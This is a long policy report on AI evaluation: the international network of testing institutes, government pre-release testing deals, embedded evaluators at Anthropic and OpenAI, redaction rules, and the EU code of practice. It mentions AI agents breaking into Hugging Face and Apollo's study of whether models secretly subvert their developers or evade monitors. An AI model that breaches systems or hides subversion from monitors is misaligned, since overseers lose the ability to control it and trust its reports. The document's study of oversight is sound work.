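In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety" from the name, which the UK announcement did not discuss.

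The US has described its own aims in the Network separately. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The document does not give these as reasons for the name.

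After San Diego, the members published the points on which they agreed. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists clear objectives, repeatable methods, estimates of uncertainty and attention to different languages among them. Several of these follow directly from the joint exercises. The members did not settle harder questions, including what information evaluators should share and how much freedom a standard report template should allow.

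Underdal's law would predict roughly this result for a text that every member must accept. But the science of testing is young and experts may disagree in good faith, so the result doesn't prove that a reluctant member blocked anything. NIST wrote that the consensus reflected much of CAISI's existing work, so the US has influenced the Network's guidance even though it played little part in the two larger exercises.

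The Network's first full guidance document followed in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It is written for independent evaluators and concentrates on automatically graded tests, because new evaluators will probably start with those (NAAIMES, 2026). According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members planned to write more guidance next, particularly on agents.

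During the 2025 exercise, members noticed that agents sometimes mishandled sensitive data even when no attacker was involved. Singapore and South Korea followed this up with a joint study, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). It gave agents 12 routine jobs, such as setting up a new employee, and checked for mistakes like sending internal information to outsiders. Both countries' institutes contributed scenarios, software and scoring rules. They shared the work more equally than members did in the 2025 exercise, which is easier to manage with two partners than with nine.

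### A proposal for three levels of membership

Just before the first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed tiered membership as a possible way for the Network to admit more countries without becoming too unwieldy to get things done.

| Level | Who would belong | What they would get | What they would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
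| Core | Countries with an established institute or equivalent body | Votes, leadership of working groups and all shared resources | Active part in all the Network's work |
| Associate | Countries whose governments have only begun work on AI safety | Places in working groups and some shared resources, but no vote | Contributions to working groups |
| Observer | Other countries, companies, universities and international bodies | Places in particular projects | Expert advice |

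The proposal also suggests a secretariat in which the countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and US, would hold permanent seats while other core members took turns. Particular Chinese organisations or researchers could take part as associates or observers if members didn't want the Chinese government to join. Companies would be observers only, because a larger role might let them steer the bodies that test their products.

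The plan works well for newcomers. A country without an institute could learn from the others before taking on heavy duties, and wouldn't gain a vote over work it couldn't yet do. The plan is less suited to a capable member that doesn't want to take part. Membership levels depend mainly on what a country has built, so the US would qualify as a core member and probably hold a permanent seat. It would then have to take an active part in all the Network's work, including tests like the 2025 one of agents, whose report doesn't list the US as a participant. The proposal doesn't explain what would happen to a core member that stayed away.

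In practice, the Network has grouped its members by project. Two or three institutes led each exercise, and others contributed what they could, such as translation, grading or analysis. Kenya could contribute tasks on fraud without first proving that its institute was as developed as Britain's, and the US could lead the pilot and then take a smaller role. Adan and colleagues also recommend temporary working groups for single projects, which fit the Network's practice better than the fixed levels in their plan.

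Fixed levels would also have given members little reason to move up. In the earlier example of five developers, tiers encouraged deeper commitments only if members of the upper tier could withhold something the others wanted. The Network publishes its reports for everyone, so an associate would lose little by staying at that level. A vote and the right to lead projects might still attract a country with Kenya's experience.

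Test results from unreleased models would be the most valuable to withhold, but core membership is too broad for sharing them, so some core members might not see them. Adan and colleagues warn that developers may be less willing to sign testing agreements if they know the findings will be shared widely. They would also limit methods for national security tests to governments that already share intelligence.

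### What developers let governments test

In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models for research and testing, both before and after release. Later that year, the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published their findings. In the same months, the two were working with Singapore on the Llama pilot, so the partners accepted more participants for a model that was already public than for unreleased ones.

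In May 2026, CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the agreements allow the government to test models before and after release and to do related research. They include xAI, which is not part of the Frontier Model Forum and so is not covered by the industry's own sharing agreement.

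Separate agreements also limit the damage one reluctant developer can do. If Microsoft allowed only a week of testing, Google could still allow a month. But each developer can point to a rival's easier terms and ask for the same, and a government that wants everyone to sign may give in.

The government can also change the terms to suit its priorities. CAISI has renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By late October 2026, the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A developer that plans its releases around government testing therefore has to allow for changes on both sides.

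### Testing with the safeguards switched off

The May 2026 agreements let developers supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Suppose an institute asks two versions of a model the same 100 questions about making a chemical weapon. The ordinary version gives useful help with four, and the version without safeguards gives useful help with 60. The first result reflects what a casual user could get, while the second is closer to what an attacker could get by stealing the model or finding a jailbreak that works every time.

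An institute that tests only the ordinary version of a model could easily conclude that the model contains little information about chemical weapons, when it contains a lot and usually declines to share it. Testers need both versions, because the one without safeguards can't show whether the safeguards work. Digital Policy Alert writes that developers "may" provide versions without safeguards, so an unwilling developer could offer only the ordinary one.

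Governments also want questions that the models haven't already seen. The Network's exercises relied largely on public benchmarks, which may already be in training data. The US centre has worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a private set of 600 chemistry questions that either an honest chemist or someone planning harm could ask. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale keeps the data out of circulation.

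Scale tested about 30 leading models on DualChem. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use for the question. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A test of openly harmful requests would have missed this, because the problem arises with questions that look innocent.

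### Whether findings can travel between governments

A finding about an unreleased model may contain secrets that the developer or the government wants to protect. In late 2024, the US and UK institutes published findings about models they had tested before release, but a government could classify a more alarming result even if the developer were willing to disclose it.

Findings can also circulate widely inside one government. In November 2024, the US set up a taskforce on AI and national security that includes its AI institute, the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and others. These bodies have expertise in weapons and infrastructure that a standards agency lacks, so their help can make tests more realistic. If a developer signs an agreement with a standards agency, defence and intelligence officials are still likely to take an interest in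 the results.

Adan and colleagues argue that passing findings abroad would spare institutes from repeating each other's work and would inform countries that have no access to the model. In the joint tests of 2024, both institutes examined the models, so neither had to rely wholly on the other's account. That works for two governments that a developer trusts, but it would be hard to repeat with ten, because each institute needs staff who can run the tests and computers secure enough to protect the results.

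Governments could share only a flaw and its fix with everyone else, as developers can when they warn one another. Suppose the US institute learns that an unreleased model can break into a type of router that Kenyan hospitals use. The institute could help Kenya protect the hospitals without giving Kenya's institute access to the model, though Kenya would have to trust the American finding.

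## Independent evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A government institute that tests a model before release can find out what the model does, but it learns much less about how the company trained the model or whether staff follow the company's own safety rules. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access to a developer's systems and staff similar to an employee's, could investigate both. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also offer "employee-like access".

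*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a mid-October Reuters story published by CNA, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing leaks of trade secrets, had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic eventually gave one evaluator, METR, broad access, while OpenAI gave four evaluators narrower assignments.

### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

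Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. This helps because outsiders often don't know which documents to ask for.

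News reports differ on what Anthropic excluded. CNA wrote that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture would "remain off limits". According to an earlier version of the story, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic can remove customer data, privileged information and "certain" details of architecture from METR's reports. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, describes this information as both off limits and removable from the reports.

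Access to information that METR can't publish still affects what it can conclude. Suppose Anthropic changed a model's design so that less of its reasoning appeared as readable text. If METR could study the design, it could warn that the model had become harder to monitor without publishing the design itself. Without that access, it might notice that monitoring had got worse but not find out why.

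Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only within narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR had also assessed redactions a year earlier, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. METR (2025) read both the full and redacted drafts and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. This gave readers an outside opinion on redactions they couldn't check themselves.

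Because METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, it also has to keep each developer's secrets from the other. It sorts company data into four categories by sensitivity, gives each employee as few permissions as possible and puts barriers between staff to contain sensitive information (METR, 2026).

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners and regulators have decades of experience. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents. That is a good argument against treating a METR report as proof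 that Anthropic has no serious problems, but six people can still find serious problems in whatever they choose to examine.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic gives independent evaluators three levels of access. At the lowest level, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs the company's approval to publish. At the middle level, it receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can dispute in public. The top level, which only METR has reached, adds employee-like access, but its publication rights are similar to those at the middle level.

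SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In October, Anthropic was in talks with Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into.

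Starting with a narrow project lets a developer see how an evaluator handles secrets before showing it more. But SecureBio knows that Anthropic will read its review before deciding whether to promote it, which gives SecureBio a reason to be gentle. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing the promotion criteria in advance and basing them on security and competence.

### OpenAI's four assignments

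OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November and linked it to the White House Accord on AI safety, which OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in September. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post that quotes the announcement at length, describes a separate task for each assessor.

| Assessor | Task | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
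| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings, but not results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training, to correct unwanted behaviour | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

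Apollo's team of six will spend four months checking four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The team will get saved versions of models from different stages of training, relevant training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. Outside testers who send questions to a finished model can't examine most of this.

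OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It can also redact evidence from Apollo's reports, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns from talking to staff, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might say that a monitoring system was down for a weekend. Apollo can report the outage if it finds evidence of it in the system's records. If Apollo doesn't have the records and OpenAI won't confirm the outage, Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but OpenAI controls both the confirmation and much of the evidence Apollo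 could use instead.

METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. In October, METR had outlined a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.

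Comparing METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI shows how much the word "embedded" can cover.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about models subverting their developers |
| Who takes part? | Six METR employees | A team of six, for four months |
| What access do they get? | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams have | Selected models, data and records, and approved staff |
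| Who keeps the data? | No published rule, though METR works on Anthropic's hardware | No published rule |
| Who sees the results? | The public, with redactions in fixed categories | The public, with redactions and limits on what staff say |
| How can a member leave? | Not reported | Not reported |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which staff they can speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) thezvi's objection is probably more important: none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An employee-like evaluator could check this, unlike one confined to a single training run.

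The assignments are still useful because METR and Apollo may find faults in unreleased models that OpenAI's own tests missed, and OpenAI could fix them before launch. But the four projects are too narrow to count as an inspection of the whole company.

### Talking to staff, and the dismissals at OpenAI

If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors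 could ask to speak to other employees.

An employee who has to ask OpenAI for permission to talk to Apollo can't remain anonymous. For example, an engineer who knew that her team had skipped a safety check would have to tell OpenAI that she wanted to talk before she could report it to Apollo. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews, which would remove this obstacle.

OpenAI staff had particular reason to be careful. On 1 October, the company said it had dismissed three researchers, whom the press identified as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. thezvi writes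 that all three researchers were closely involved with METR's report on it.

OpenAI denies that it punished the three safety researchers for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement, in which the company said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in an open letter. OpenAI declined to discuss the details.

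Balesni later said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they had to after Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

Outsiders can't tell from this whether the dismissals were fair. The researchers may have shared something that OpenAI had good reason to protect. But even a justified dismissal can make other employees nervous about talking to an evaluator if they don't know exactly what the researchers did wrong. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing individual cases by publishing what employees may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

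### One unwelcome finding under three publication rules

The right to publish matters most when a finding would embarrass the developer. Suppose a developer has told the public that it monitors all its AI agents. An embedded evaluator discovers that 6,000 of 20,000 agents ran without monitoring for 19 days, because the monitoring system couldn't read the output of a newly designed model. The evaluator asks for those agents' records to check whether they did anything harmful, and the developer refuses.

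A developer with a veto can block the report or offer to approve a milder version, perhaps one recommending "improvements to coverage". The developer may well fix the fault, but the public continues to believe that it monitors every agent.

A veto also distorts the record. If ten evaluations produce four unfavourable reports and the developer blocks three of them, readers see seven reports, one of which is unfavourable. The share of unfavourable reports then appears to be 14% instead of 40%. Readers could correct for this only if they knew how many evaluations had taken place.

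Suppose the developer can redact only **fixed categories**: customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. It can remove the explanation of why the monitoring failed, because that would reveal the model's architecture. It can't remove the 6,000 agents, the 19 days or the conflict with its public claim. The evaluator can add that the missing passage explains the cause of the failure and doesn't weaken the finding.

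Fixing the categories in advance stops the developer from inventing a reason for secrecy after it reads the draft. But the protection depends on how narrow the categories are. If they included anything that might help a competitor, the developer could remove the number of agents, the most important figure in the report, by arguing that it reveals the scale of the company's research.

If the evaluator could publish freely and stated what it couldn't check, the report would contain the whole finding, including the cause. Readers would also learn that the developer refused to hand over the agents' records, so nobody outside the company knows whether the unmonitored agents caused harm. They may find this more worrying than the gap in monitoring.

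A developer that can't redact anything is likely to show evaluators less. It might withhold all documents about the new model, and the evaluator might never find out. The evaluator's statement of limits might not reveal this, because it can list only the omissions the evaluator knows about.

For work that requires deep access, the most sensible rule is probably to combine fixed categories of redaction with a statement of limits. The developer can then share secrets with evaluators without having them published, and readers learn which conclusions depend on evidence they can't see. METR's October proposal included public statements about both redactions and limits on access.

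### What evaluators have published so far

METR's most extensive investigation of Anthropic was separate from the embedded programme and began before it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. It published its report on 5 November, and uncutnews.ch reprinted it in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

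Benchmark scores gave a similar estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI probably accounts for much of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure came from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge their own productivity.

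Anthropic's right to redact this report was much broader than the one it announced for embedded evaluators in October. It could remove any non-public information, and it removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, state whether they depended on redacted material, and provide a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

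In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks to further progress. METR found no sign of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, that would stop progress within a year. But its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its final view. Because of the redactions, outside experts can't check whether METR's latest interpretation is better than its earlier ones.

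"We redacted a lot," Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what caused the acceleration would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable safety argument for hiding a research method, but it is harder to judge whether it justifies all the redactions, because the redacted passages were also commercially valuable and only Anthropic and METR have seen them.

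METR's conclusions were inconvenient for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for slower development. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of the report, said Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

In May 2026, before it had employee-level access, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey whose small sample and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. A reviewer with fairly limited access can therefore expose a bad argument, but it needs deeper access to measure for itself how quickly research is accelerating.

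Other METR publications gave developers different powers over what was published, so some are less independent than others and warrant less trust. For the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, four companies let METR test internal models and could approve which non-public evidence appeared, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5, and METR approved the final version. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach opened by stating that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those noted.

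OpenAI's embedded programme will take longer to judge. Apollo's four-month project had no public start date when the-geek.ru's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* described it in November, so Apollo is unlikely to finish before March 2027.

### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September, with Faculty leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025.

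In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to this sort of relationship, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic expects evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it. Accenture's arrangement is hard to reconcile with the funding condition.

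The joint business is probably a greater concern than the evaluation fee. Suppose a consulting firm earns $20 million from assessing a developer and $300 million from helping customers use the developer's models. A contract can guarantee the $20 million whatever the firm finds, but a damaging report could still drive away the customers who provide the $300 million. US law bars accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, for much the same reason.

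METR, which takes no payment for its assessments, avoids both problems. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund METR. But a developer that disliked METR's findings could withdraw the free access and usage credit it gives METR.

Goodfire's position is different again, because it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers improve their models. thezvi thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an organisation that helps correct a model shouldn't be the only one to judge whether the correction worked.

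### Whether refusing narrow terms improves them

An evaluator that dislikes a developer's terms can refuse them and hope for a better offer, but the developer may hire a more compliant evaluator instead. The right choice depends partly on who that replacement would be. Suppose an evaluation is worth 10 to the public on broad terms and 4 on narrow ones, while the replacement's work would be worth 1. If q is the probability that the developer responds to a refusal by offering broad terms, and it otherwise hires the replacement, then refusing narrow terms is better on average when 10q + 1(1 − q) exceeds 4, or when q is above one third.

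If the pliant evaluator would do harm by giving false reassurance, its work might be worth −2, in which case refusing makes sense only when q is above one half. A good evaluator should therefore be more reluctant to refuse when a bad one would replace it. This calculation covers only one contract, though. If a respected evaluator accepts a veto, other developers can cite its example, so accepting may do more harm in the long term.

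Developers can't easily replace a strong evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum says few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models. But a developer can reduce its dependence on any one evaluator by dividing the work among several, as OpenAI did. If one of four assessors refuses the developer's terms, the other three can continue and the developer can still say it has embedded evaluators.

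Events at Anthropic are some evidence that bargaining in public works. In one week of October, Reuters revealed that developers wanted control over publication, METR published its own proposal, and Anthropic announced terms without a veto. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. But Anthropic had already committed to embedded evaluators and was under political pressure after its agents' break-ins, so METR's firmness may not have been decisive.

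METR accepted limited terms from Anthropic for at least a year before it got employee-level access. During that time it published criticism and showed that it could keep secrets, which probably made Anthropic more willing to expand METR's access. The same approach has achieved less at OpenAI, where METR accepted a narrower assignment than it had proposed.

Evaluators would have more leverage if they agreed on minimum terms. A developer needs only one evaluator to accept its terms, so the one with the lowest standards can undercut the rest. METR's proposal and the open letter could help by giving journalists and regulators a standard to compare each contract against, even if a consulting firm ignores it.

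Short contracts also give evaluators a chance to renegotiate. Transluce's first assignment at OpenAI lasts six weeks, and both sides intend to follow it with about eight weeks of work on broader terms in early 2027. If OpenAI offers the same narrow access again, Transluce can publish what it learned, decline to continue, and explain what it would have needed.

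## When large firms refuse: the EU code, the planned standards body and the White House Accord

Anthropic and OpenAI argued with evaluators over terms, but both had agreed to give them access. Other large companies have declined to join some arrangements. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. In 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed a shared standards body for AI safety, but both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that September. The Accord requires the least of the three, so Underdal's law predicts their choices fairly well. Unlike the American arrangements, the EU code is backed by a law that companies must obey even if they refuse to sign the code.

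### What the EU code adds to the law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than ten trillion trillion (10^25) calculations.

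The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these general duties into specific steps. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter contains the rules on outside evaluation and incidents, and it applies only to models with systemic risk.

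Before releasing such a model, a signatory must normally have qualified independent evaluators test it, in addition to running its own tests. It can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also proceed without them if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

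After releasing a model, the signatory must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any reasoning the model writes out. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow its policy on disclosing flaws, and it ordinarily can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. SecureBio has weaker rights in its review for Anthropic, because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. But the code lets each developer decide how many evaluators are adequate, so a reluctant developer could admit very few.

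The code also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

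The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports go to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A rival developer with the same weakness learns nothing from the reports unless an authority passes on a warning.

### xAI signs one chapter and Meta signs none

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions over-reach. The copyright chapter requires developers to respect a website's signals that automated software should not collect its content.

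Letting companies sign by chapter had much the same effect as the separate limits in Gilligan's model. If xAI had been required to sign the whole code or none of it, it might have refused over copyright, and the EU would have lost xAI's promise to use outside evaluators. The EU gave up fairly little, because xAI still has copyright and transparency duties under the Act and must show the Commission by other means how it meets them.

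Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign any part of the EU code. He argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also expected it to slow the development and use of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build products on them. Kaplan pointed out that more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to pause the Act.

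Kaplan had a point that the code goes beyond the Act. The Act's preamble allows internal or independent testing, but the code normally requires independent testing. The code also gives developers five days to report the theft of a model, which the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention. A company that objects to these additions can reasonably decline to commit to them.

His complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to accept, because signing would have removed some of it. If an intruder steals a model that later helps someone cause a death, a signatory knows the code's deadline for reporting the death, while a company outside the code that waits twelve days has to persuade the Commission that the delay wasn't "undue". But signing would also have committed Meta to terms such as "adequate number", whose meaning the Commission may dispute.

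Meta could have done as xAI did and signed the safety chapter alone. That it didn't suggests its objections went further than copyright.

### How the Commission's powers change the value of refusing

A company that refuses the code must still test its models, manage their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. It also has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. These legal duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, so refusing the code carried little immediate risk.

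Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €150 billion could be fined up to €4.5 billion. It can also fine developers for withholding documents or denying access to a model. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

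A developer that signs the code chooses its own outside evaluators from those who qualify. If a developer that hasn't signed it submits weak evidence, the Commission can appoint experts and seek access, including to source code. A company that refused to sign in order to keep outsiders away from its models could therefore have them examined by outsiders it didn't choose. Signatories can face the same inspections, but they have an agreed way to show compliance first.

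In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission told companies outside the code to expect more requests for information and access, because it would know less about their methods. It suggested they compare their measures with the code's. This partly supports Kaplan's complaint, since the code becomes a benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

Suppose a hypothetical developer would spend €30 million a year following the code and €22 million using its own method. Before August 2026, refusing to sign saved it €8 million a year. Suppose that from that month, refusing also adds €5 million a year in work to answer requests and raises the chance of a €400 million fine by one percentage point, an expected cost of €4 million. Refusing then costs €31 million a year, €1 million more than signing.

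A developer might still save money by refusing to sign if the Commission readily accepts its method. The benefit of refusing also depends on how willing the Commission is to use its powers against American companies, whose government has objected to European technology fines. Either way, refusing benefits a developer less than it did in 2025, and the EU achieved this without weakening the code to get Meta to sign.

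### From Hassabis's proposal to a private standards body

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so a company that refuses an American arrangement risks less. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body that could eventually change this. Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, describes a scheme that would begin with voluntary testing. Developers would submit models 30 days before making them widely available, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. It would update its tests every quarter. Governments could make the procedure compulsory once it was shown to work.

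Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that regulates American brokers. The brokers pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that refuses to join generally has to give up that business.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had held working-group meetings on a standards body since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on 15 September, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported.

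The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order on one. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports only that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts draw on the same story from The Information, which relied on unnamed sources. They are compatible, but neither shows how much the executives' opposition mattered. President Trump was already hostile to regulation, so the order might have failed anyway.

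The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Altman had already argued that the leading developers should set up a body even without government support. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the companies were going ahead on their own and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

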